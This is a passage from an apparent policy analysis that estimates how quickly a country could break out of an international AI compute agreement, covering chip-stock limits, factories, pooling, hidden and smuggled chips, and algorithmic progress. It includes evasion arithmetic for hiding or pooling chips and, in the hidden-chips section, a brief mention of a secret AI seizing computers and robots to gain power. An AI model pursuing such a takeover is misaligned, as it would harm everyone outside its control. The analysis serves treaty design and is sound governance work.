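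In the next example, a party starts with a million usable H100-equivalents and doubles them every nine months, the slower rate. Its target is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and its fixed delay is 60 days.

| Months under the cap | H100-equivalents | Computing time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 145 days | 205 days |
| 9 | 2 million | 72 days | 132 days |
| 18 | 4 million | 36 days | 96 days |
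| 27 | 8 million | 18 days | 78 days |
| 36 | 16 million | 9 days | 69 days |

Breakout time falls by two thirds in three years without any violation. Most of the drop comes in the first eighteen months, and after that the fixed delay makes up most of the remaining time. The later rows also assume that a party can use ever larger fleets in one run, which may not hold. If a party's largest usable cluster stayed at 2 million chips, its breakout time would remain at 132 days however many more chips it bought.

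Growth on this scale may not continue under an agreement. Firms buy chips partly to train larger models, and a cap would remove that reason, though demand from users could replace it. The main argument for letting stocks grow anyway is the value of the services they provide, and Gan's model of a pause also includes growth in computing. But lowering the cap cannot offset the growth. To keep the 145 days of computing time in the first row, a government would have to keep the party's usable stock at or below a million chips.

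## Calculating breakout time under a limit on chip stocks

A party that leaves a chip-stock limit starts with few chips, so its breakout time depends on how fast those chips compute and how quickly it can get more. The formula used for a training-run cap still applies. Turned round, it gives the largest run a party can finish in a given time:

Largest run = chips × useful speed per chip × time

A stock limit restricts the rate of computing but not the total, because a training run can continue for as long as the chips work. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, a thousand H100-equivalents would perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft.

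Published calculations suggest that 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip is somewhat low. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 370,000 H100-equivalents, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together these figures imply that the site could perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. At the lower speed it would perform 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a sixth less.

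A second calculation assumes much faster chips. In Epoch AI's estimate of how large a national AI project could become, 27 million H100-equivalents perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Each would have to perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which an H100 could reach only in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the computing times below would be about 70 percent shorter.

The next table is an illustration. It keeps the speed at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assumes that every chip works on one run, the stock never changes, and there is no fixed delay.

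| H100-equivalents held | FLOP computed in a year | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 years | 400 years |
| 3,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 years | 130 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1,450 days | 40 years |
| 30,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 145 days | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 48 days | 16 months |
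| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 14.5 days | 145 days |

With a stock of 10,000 chips, reaching the smaller target would take four years. To comply with a limit that low, the United States would have to give up about 99.9 percent of the chips on its territory.

Estimates for small stocks are more reliable than those for large ones. Meta has already trained a model on 16,384 chips, so a run on 10,000 needs no untested networking. The fixed 60-day delay also matters less, since it adds only 4 percent to a run of 1,450 days.

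Unless the agreement also forbids the target training run, a party can start it lawfully. Using 10,000 chips for three years, it could complete three quarters of the smaller target before it gave notice, and it would then need less than another year to finish. A stock limit without a training-run cap therefore delays a party that is willing to wait but doesn't stop it.

### Chips that wear out or become outdated

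Nobody will finish a 40-year training run on the same machines. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, a reader suggested that most graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, break after about five years of use. The reader gave no data, so the five-year figure is an assumption.

If a party cannot replace its chips, their working life puts an upper limit on what it can ever compute:

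Largest possible run = chips × useful speed per chip × working life

If chips last five years, 10,000 H100-equivalents could compute 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before they failed. That is enough for the smaller target but only an eighth of the larger one. A party would need at least 7,900 chips to reach the smaller target and 79,000 to reach the larger. A stock limit can prevent a party from reaching a target, rather than only delay it, only if the limit is low and the party has no source of new chips.

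Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that advanced chips are also hard to stockpile because they improve so quickly that a generation becomes outdated within years or even months. A company that stops buying new chips can no longer compete at the frontier. He builds on this in his proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they had an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI.

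His point applies to a race, where rivals keep buying newer chips, and much less to a target fixed in FLOP. An H100 bought in 2024 will be just as fast in 2030, if it still works. It will use more electricity than a newer chip for the same computation, but a government attempting a breakout probably won't mind the extra cost. Outdated chips would lengthen breakout time only if the target rose, for example because other countries also left the agreement and started training on better chips.

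Improvements in chips can also weaken a limit that counts physical chips. If an agreement let a party hold 10,000 chips of any kind, the party could replace H100s with Google's TPUv7s, which are about 2.3 times as fast, and cut its time to reach the smaller target from 1,450 days to about 630. A limit stated in H100-equivalents would require the party to hold fewer chips as they became faster.

### Rebuilding the stock

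The first table assumes that a party acquires no chips after it leaves, which is unlikely if it is serious about breaking out. Suppose instead that new chips arrive at a steady rate and the party adds each one to the run on the day it arrives. Let S be the starting stock, A the number of chips added per day, and W the work in the target run, measured in chip-days.

After t days, the original chips have contributed S × t chip-days. The party has also received A × t new ones. On average they have worked for half the period, so they have contributed A × t² ÷ 2. The party finishes when the two contributions add up to the target:

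S × t + A × t² ÷ 2 = W

Solving for t gives the computing time:

t = (√(S² + 2 × A × W) − S) ÷ A

For the smaller target, W is about 14.5 million chip-days. A party that starts with 10,000 chips and adds 20,000 a month, or about 660 a day, finishes in about 195 days and by then holds about 138,000 chips. Without deliveries, it would need 1,450 days.

The next table, also an illustration, varies the deliveries. The party always starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, deliveries begin on the first day, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

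| H100-equivalents added per month | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,450 days | 40 years |
| 5,000 | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| 20,000 | 195 days | 21 months |
| 100,000 | 91 days | 10 months |

None of these rates is large by current standards. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that the world is adding roughly 1.6 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents a month in 2026, so 20,000 a month is about 1 percent of that.

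When deliveries are large compared with the starting stock, breakout time is close to √(2 × W ÷ A), so a party must quadruple its deliveries to halve it. A target ten times larger takes only about three times as long, because the party computes faster as more chips arrive. Most analysts are unsure of the target by a factor of ten, and this leads to a smaller error in breakout time than it would with a fixed stock.

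The starting stock matters little in this case. With 20,000 chips arriving each month, a party that begins with 10,000 chips reaches the smaller target in 195 days, and one that begins with none reaches it in 210. Negotiators would therefore gain only 15 days by lowering the limit from 10,000 to zero. They would gain far more by restricting deliveries or delaying the first one. If the party with 10,000 chips must wait 120 days for its first delivery, its breakout time rises from 195 days to about 306. If it must wait a year, its breakout time rises to about 532 days.

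### Factories and the equipment inside them

The delivery rate depends mainly on which factories the party controls after it leaves the agreement. An agreement could allow only enough production to replace chips that wear out. A country with 10,000 chips that last five years would need 2,000 new ones a year. If the old chips failed on schedule, its stock would not grow after withdrawal. Even if every old chip kept running past its expected life, the stock would take five years to double. A factory sized for replacement needs at least one full chip lifetime to double a stock of any size.

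In the best case for the country, replacement production would cut the time for the smaller target from 1,450 days to about 1,110. A factory producing 20,000 chips a month would cut it to 195 days. Spare production capacity is therefore a larger danger than the permitted stock, and inspectors would have to check a factory's maximum output as well as its current output.

Scher and colleagues treat factories more strictly than chips for a similar reason. Article VI of their draft includes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. In their commentary on the article, they explain that a chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity could produce chips for many years. They worry especially about a country that joins the agreement, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws.

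To see when this argument holds, suppose a country with 10,000 H100-equivalents leaves the agreement after importing either 100,000 more or the equipment to make 20,000 a month. All the earlier assumptions apply, and in the second case the factory is already running.

| Import before withdrawal (illustrative) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 130 days | 3.6 years |
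| Equipment to make 20,000 a month | 195 days | 21 months |

The factory takes about ten months to contribute more computing than the shipment. If a country could reach a target sooner than that, imported chips are the greater danger, and a presumption of approval looks risky. Article VI is easier to justify for larger targets and for agreements that last decades, because the imported chips eventually wear out while the factory keeps making more.

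Few countries could keep a chip factory running without foreign suppliers. According to the same commentary, TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the processors' finest features, and two or three companies make most of the high-speed memory. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each sensitive item on the export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If foreign suppliers stop deliveries when a country withdraws, the breakout calculation should include only the chips that country can make by itself, which might be none for some years.

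The draft's commentary also discusses banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. The world would also lose any benefits the banned chips could have brought to medicine, business or science.

A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion went further and proposed destroying much of the existing chip stock, the factories, and the equipment needed to build new factories. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that breakout would take a decade or more after dismantling, but neither figure comes from a detailed study.

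Even so, a country left with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the smaller target in four years, long before it had rebuilt a factory. Its chips would fail before it reached the larger target. Dismantling the industry therefore protects well against a very large run but much less against one the size of Grok 4's, unless the agreement also cuts the remaining stock below the 7,900 chips needed to finish that smaller run.

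### How quickly data centres go up

New chips also need buildings with power, cooling and fast networks. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built its Colossus data centre in Tennessee in 122 days, after being told to expect 24 months, and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 and reached 200,000 five and a half months later, in mid-February 2025. The two sources may be timing different stages of the work.

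Finke bases a four-month notice period on a similar record and gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that construction on that scale could take two years or less.

Fitting out the building takes much of this time. When satellite images show a finished roof, Epoch AI by default assumes another 150 days before the site begins operating, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. It assumes a longer delay if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

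Once a site is ready, its chip stock can grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site went from about 92,000 H100-equivalents in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026, or roughly 100,000 a month. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from none in late January 2026 to 450,000 in mid-April. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre, the largest Chinese example among these sites, doubled from 66,000 to 130,000 around the turn of the year. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

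All these companies were buying from a chip industry at full production, and most had ordered their chips well in advance. A country leaving a strict stock limit would have neither advantage, so the companies' speeds are best read as how fast construction can go when chips are plentiful.

The site that can be built soonest doesn't always give the shortest breakout time. Suppose a party with 10,000 H100-equivalents can open a site with either 100,000 more after 122 days or a million more after 12 months. The larger site would be close in size to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI projected at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. In this example, the original chips run throughout, each new site opens all at once, and the party has obtained the chips to fill it.

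| Site (illustrative) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 more after 122 days | 8 months | 3.9 years |
| 1,000,000 more after 12 months | 12 months | 17 months |

The smaller site reaches the smaller target four months sooner than the larger site, but takes more than two years longer to reach the larger target. An analyst who only added the four-month construction record to a computing time would miss the second route.

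Construction may not delay a party that already has empty buildings. A stock limit that removed millions of chips from existing data centres would leave behind the halls, power lines and cooling systems. Unless the agreement also required parties to dismantle those sites or convert them to other uses, a withdrawing party could install new chips as fast as they arrived.

### Pooling lawful holdings

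A chip-stock limit can fail without anyone breaking it if it applies to each firm separately. Suppose every firm may hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. One firm would need four years to reach the smaller target, but a government that ordered 50 firms to combine their chips would have 500,000 and could finish in 29 days. Because the limit wouldn't restrict the number of firms, a country could also expand its potential stock by letting people found new ones.

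The pooled chips would start out in many places, which would slow them down. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even though it used proper AI chips. People have mostly attempted such runs without a government's resources, so the figure doesn't prove that larger ones are impossible. A company with fast private links between its data centres can train across several of them, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

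Pooling the chips would be attractive even with large losses. If slow links cut the 500,000 chips to a quarter of their normal speed, the run would take about 116 days. If the government instead moved them all into one building, kept them idle during a 150-day fit-out and then trained at full speed, it would finish in about six months. The losses in both examples are assumed, but both times are far shorter than the four years that the limit appears to guarantee.

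Small holdings can add up in the same way. Scher and colleagues would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and 6,250 of these would contain 100,000 chips, which at full speed could reach the smaller target in 145 days. But ordinary internet connections would make full speed unrealistic, and it would be hard to organise thousands of owners secretly. Phones and home computers are an even weaker source of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world.

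Setting the limit for the whole country, and counting every chip within its borders and every chip its firms rent abroad, remedies pooling by firms.

### Hidden chips

The next table adds a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents to each of three declared stocks to show how much hidden chips can shorten breakout time under a low limit. This illustration uses the smaller target and assumes no deliveries, no fixed delay and every chip on the same run.

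| Declared H100-equivalents | Time without hidden chips | Time with 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,450 days | 130 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 72 days |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 13 days |

The same hidden stock shortens breakout time by more than 90 percent in the first row and by less than 10 percent in the last. It also limits how much further cuts to the declared stock can lengthen breakout time. If a party has 100,000 hidden chips, cutting its declared stock from 10,000 to zero lengthens breakout time only from 130 days to 145. Once the declared stock is well below the likely hidden stock, negotiators would do better to look for hidden chips than to press for a lower limit.

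How many chips a country could hide is uncertain, and most published estimates come from one group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author did some of the writing for the scenario, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, while the other 1.5 percent might stay hidden. Most chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records would lead to many of the rest.

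The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI computing China could divert if it began a year before a deal and the United States carried out its side competently. It gives an 80 percent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total without leaving unambiguous evidence. These figures are the forecasters' judgements, and the project's staff say they had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

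These small percentages represent large numbers of chips. About 14 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, taking the middle of the earlier range, so the diversion estimate corresponds to between 14,000 and about 200,000 chips. On their own, 14,000 chips could reach the smaller target in 34 months, and 200,000 could reach it in about 10 weeks. The untraced 1.5 percent would be 210,000 chips, which would take about 69 days.

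Smuggling gives some idea of whether such shares are realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, but its median estimate of the number smuggled into China is 660,000. That is about 3 percent of all the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain untraced. The comparison is imperfect because American export controls didn't come with inspectors inside China, and a joint search might find many of those chips. The estimate is still a reason to test any proposed limit against a hidden stock of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

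Astral Codex Ten also reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gives the violator a decisive advantage over everyone else. The breakout time of 69 days is shorter because it covers only the time needed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hidden stock of chips can be more than enough to match a frontier model from 2025 and still be far too small to overtake everyone else.

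### Whether a smaller world stock makes hiding more dangerous

In the *AI 2040* discussion, the AI Futures Project used this difference to question the proposal to dismantle the chip industry. It argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, in which the declared stock keeps growing, but might gain a great deal in a world that had given up advanced computing. By 2040, the hidden project might have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating over how to restart. The AI Futures Project presented this as a possibility and said that the overall comparison wasn't obvious.

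The reader who had proposed dismantling answered that hidden chips would wear out after about five years, and the project would have no factory to replace them. The reader also argued that governments that had just destroyed their own chip-making machines would take enforcement very seriously, and put the chance that espionage would expose a hidden project at over 70 percent. Finally, the reader argued that a secret AI would have fewer computers and robots to take over, which would make it harder for it to gain power.

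The argument about wear is weaker than it sounds for a stock of this size, because 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in five years, enough to complete even the larger target with a year to spare. Wear would matter more if the project had to wait a decade for better methods before it could build anything dangerous, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The 70 percent is hard to assess because the reader's other answers depend on how governments would behave after an agreement unlike any that exists.

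The number of hidden chips tends to grow in proportion to the world stock, so a larger stock makes inspection harder. To keep the hidden stock below 100,000 H100-equivalents in a world of 14 million, inspectors would have to account for 99.3 percent of all chips. In a world of 200 million, about the number in the AI Futures Project's scenario for early 2029, they would have to account for 99.95 percent. If they still accounted for only 98.5 percent, 3 million chips would remain hidden, enough to reach the smaller target in five days.

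The disagreement is over whether the hidden stock's size or its share of the world total matters more. The share matters if the danger is that one country overtakes the others, and a large declared stock then offers some protection, as long as the deal holds. But if the danger is a particular model that nobody should build, the number of hidden chips matters more, because 500,000 chips reach a fixed target in 29 days whether the rest of the world has 14 million or 200 million. Forethought objects to growing stocks because they speed up everything once a deal collapses, which is another reason to prefer a small total. A government worried mainly about a prohibited model therefore has good reason to want few chips in the world, but it would also have to find nearly all the hidden ones.

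## Adjusting the estimate for algorithmic progress

The calculations so far assume the target run takes a fixed number of FLOP, but that number falls as methods improve. Better model designs, training settings and data each let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Analysts call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly gain. With a threefold gain, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take a third as much in a year and a ninth as much in two.

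An analyst has to adjust separately for algorithmic progress before and after a party leaves the agreement. Progress while the agreement holds reduces the compute needed for the target training run. A party with few chips has a reason to delay training if progress continues after it leaves.

### Progress while the agreement holds

The adjustment for the years of compliance is a single division:

Adjusted target run = original target run ÷ (yearly gain)ⁿ, where n is the number of years

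The table applies this adjustment to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target under each kind of limit. This illustration assumes a threefold yearly gain, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, all chips used on one run, no new chips and a fixed delay of 60 days.

| Years under the agreement | Adjusted target (FLOP) | 10,000 chips: computing time | 10,000 chips: breakout time | 1,000,000 chips: computing time | 1,000,000 chips: breakout time |
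|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,450 days | 1,510 days | 14.5 days | 75 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 482 days | 542 days | 5 days | 65 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 161 days | 221 days | 1.6 days | 62 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 54 days | 114 days | 13 hours | 61 days |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 days | 66 days | 1.4 hours | 60 days |

Computing time falls by 96 percent in three years under both limits. The party held to 10,000 chips by a chip-stock limit could then break out almost 1,400 days sooner than at the start, which cuts the warning time from four years when governments signed the limit to less than four months. The party with a million chips, bound only by a training-run cap, could break out just two weeks sooner, because the fixed delay already made up most of its 75 days.

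Algorithmic progress also weakens a cap on training runs. At a threefold yearly gain, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target falls to 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in about 5.7 years. At a sixfold gain, this takes about 3.5 years. A party could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the cap. Finke notes that a ceiling on training computation does not pause AI development, even when it is lower than developers' usual runs, because data and algorithms keep improving. Governments can respond by lowering the limits over time or by restricting research into better methods, and the draft includes research restrictions for this reason.

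The same arithmetic weakens the case for allowing small unmonitored clusters, though less than it first appears. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year for six years, 16 H100s could reach the target in 3.4 years instead of about 2,500. But together they hold less than a tenth of the memory needed to train a trillion-weight model, so better methods would have to reduce the size of the model as well as the computation before such a cluster became dangerous.

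### When it pays to wait

A party that leaves the agreement with few chips can start at once and spend years on a run whose methods become outdated, or it can start later with better methods and a smaller compute target. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) analyzed this trade-off for ordinary developers, working out when a developer facing a deadline should begin training to get the most from its budget. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the best run lasts 1/g years, and a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

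The same reasoning gives a breakout time. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, so g is 1.10 for a threefold gain and 1.79 for a sixfold one. Let T be the number of years the run would take with the methods available on the day the party leaves. If the party waits s years before it starts, then:

Total time = s + T × e^(−g × s)

The last term is the length of the run, which shrinks as the wait grows. As long as the run would take more than 1/g years, another day of waiting shortens it by more than a day. The party should therefore wait until the run would take exactly 1/g years, which happens after ln(g × T) ÷ g years. Adding the wait and the run gives:

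Shortest total time = (1 + ln(g × T)) ÷ g

This holds only when T is longer than 1/g. A party that could finish sooner than that should start immediately.

With 10,000 chips and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target, T is just under four years. The illustrative table below shows the best plan for several rates of progress. It assumes that the party receives no new chips and fixes its methods when the run begins, and that progress continues at the stated rate throughout.

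| Yearly gain | Waiting | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 months | 48 months |
| 1.5-fold | 14 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| 2-fold | 18 months | 17 months | 35 months |
| 3-fold | 16 months | 11 months | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 20-fold | 10 months | 4 months | 14 months |

Most of the 60-day fixed delay overlaps with the waiting period, because engineers can collect data and debug software before the run starts. Only the work that follows the run, such as post-training and testing, adds to the total time.

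These runs are slightly longer than the ones Epoch AI recommends to companies. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest useful run was 1.2 years, accounting for improvements in both hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI later lowered the estimate to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, after updating its inputs to yearly gains of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware performance per dollar. A party that cannot buy new chips gains nothing from better hardware, so at the same rate of algorithmic progress its longest useful run is 11 months.

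A larger target adds much less to breakout time if a party can wait for better methods before starting its run. With fixed methods, 10,000 chips would take 40 years to reach the target ten times larger, instead of four. If methods improve threefold each year, the larger target adds only the 25 months they take to improve tenfold, for a total of 52 months. A low stock limit would then lose one of its main protections, which is that chips wear out before finishing a very large run. If chips last five years, a party that waited could finish eight months before they failed. If methods improve only twofold each year, the party would need 75 months, and the chips would fail first.

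A party can also wait for better methods while complying with the agreement. It could comply for 16 months, then leave and train for 11 months. Other governments would have 11 months between the first prohibited operation and the end of the run, although the party would have made its decision 27 months before the end. Cutting its stock from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would lengthen the wait by 25 months, but the run would still take 11 months.

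A party that keeps receiving new chips gains little by delaying its training run to use better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a party that starts with 10,000 chips and receives 20,000 a month should wait only about six weeks. This reduces its breakout time for the smaller target from 195 days to 190, including the wait.

The assumption that methods stay fixed during a run is probably too strict. A reader of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with improved methods. In the extreme case, the party starts at once and applies every improvement as it appears, and the total becomes ln(1 + g × T) ÷ g, which is 18 months at a threefold gain, compared with 27 under the waiting rule. Some improvements, such as a new model design, would force the party to start again, so the actual total should lie between the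 two.

The rule also describes companies' behavior imperfectly. In the discussion of *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that tests the model against real runs, a defender of the model accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly while progress continues at recent rates. A government attempting a breakout has no market share to lose, but after an open withdrawal, 16 idle months would give its rivals time to act. The government might therefore accept a longer total time in return for an earlier start.

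### Estimates of the yearly gain

Everything above depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know poorly. Sevilla and colleagues originally relied on a measurement from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

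For language models, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results showing how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 22 months. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated because of this assumption.

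*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a later estimate of about sixfold a year, based on a much wider set of tests. The study placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same test. The researchers then estimated how much capability rises when a developer uses more computation with unchanged methods, and attributed the remaining rise to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI reports a range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year across families of models. The range is wide because the estimate of computation's effect rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. A more direct comparison in the same study gave a median of about tenfold, but individual results ran from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the researchers considered it less reliable.

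The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is also lead author of the draft agreement. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he found the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which shows how much a few models can distort the result. Overall, he expected 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

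One pair of models makes such rates easier to believe. The Chinese developer Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model about seven and a half months after a larger Qwen2.5 model. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training computation. That corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year, though a single pair chosen for its efficiency cannot establish a trend.

A critic in the discussion of the post first attributed the high figures to a few wasteful early models, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed those models and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and newer models reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is needed when the model is used. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for this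 kind of progress and made a forecast that implied about 13-fold over the following year.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure describes catching up, in which a developer matches a level that another has already reached. That developer can copy published methods, learn from the first model's outputs, and avoid ideas that failed. Frontier progress is how much further the best developer could get with a given amount of computation, without those advantages. It is harder to observe because nobody has yet trained the model in question.

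The next table illustrates how the 1,450 days of computing time on 10,000 chips would change under each estimate after three years of compliance. It uses the first table's assumptions but omits the fixed delay.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Computing time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 286 days |
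| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 54 days |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Broad capability, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 7 days |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 1.4 days |
| Scher, overall expectation | Catching up with an existing model | 20-fold | 4 hours |

In the last three rows, the fixed delay accounts for nearly all of the breakout time, so the differences between those rows hardly matter. But the choice between a gain of 1.7 and one of 6 determines whether a low stock limit still provides months of computing time after three years.

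For a target the size of Grok 4's run, the catch-up rate is the relevant one, since the model already exists. But all the catch-up figures come from a period when the rest of the industry was publishing methods and releasing models that others could learn from, and an agreement would remove much of that help. For a target larger than anything yet trained, the party would have nobody to copy, so a frontier rate is the better guide. Threefold is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a party under an agreement, and sixfold is a sensible test of whether a limit is too fragile.

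### Gains that appear only at large scale

Using a single yearly rate also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They trained small language models, adding and removing the main innovations of the past decade. Together, these innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023.

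Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The largest innovation was the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

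The study is better evidence that scale matters than of how much it matters, because its models had at most 29 million weights and the trend has to hold across about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. The study also leaves out post-training and everything discovered after 2023.

A party under a chip-stock limit can still get such gains, because they depend on the size of the run, and a party with few chips can complete a large run if it has enough time. Ten thousand H100-equivalents perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about 10,000 times the size of the 2023 run to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend. With a run that large, the party would get the full benefit of the transformer and every other known method.

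However, researchers need large runs to recognise new methods that show their value only at that scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

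The study's figures allow a rough lower bound on the rate of progress. Apart from the two scale-dependent changes, the innovations it counted produced a combined 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. If a party under a limit could achieve only gains of that kind, then after three years of compliance 10,000 chips would still need about 1,120 days to reach the smaller target, instead of 54. The 9 percent rate is an illustration and is probably too low as a forecast, because the study counted almost none of the gains from better data.

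Epoch AI's newsletter argues that data may explain most of the recent progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples written by other models, and capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. A party with few chips could use many such gains. The newsletter leaves open how much of the trend comes from data and how much from scale, and expresses doubt that either fully explains it.

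Scale dependence also affects the earlier estimates, which divide the required compute by three for each year of progress. After five years, the target run is only 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and methods that save a lot of compute in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may save less in one that small. The breakout times in the later rows of the first table are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, at least for methods of this kind.

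### Experiments under each limit

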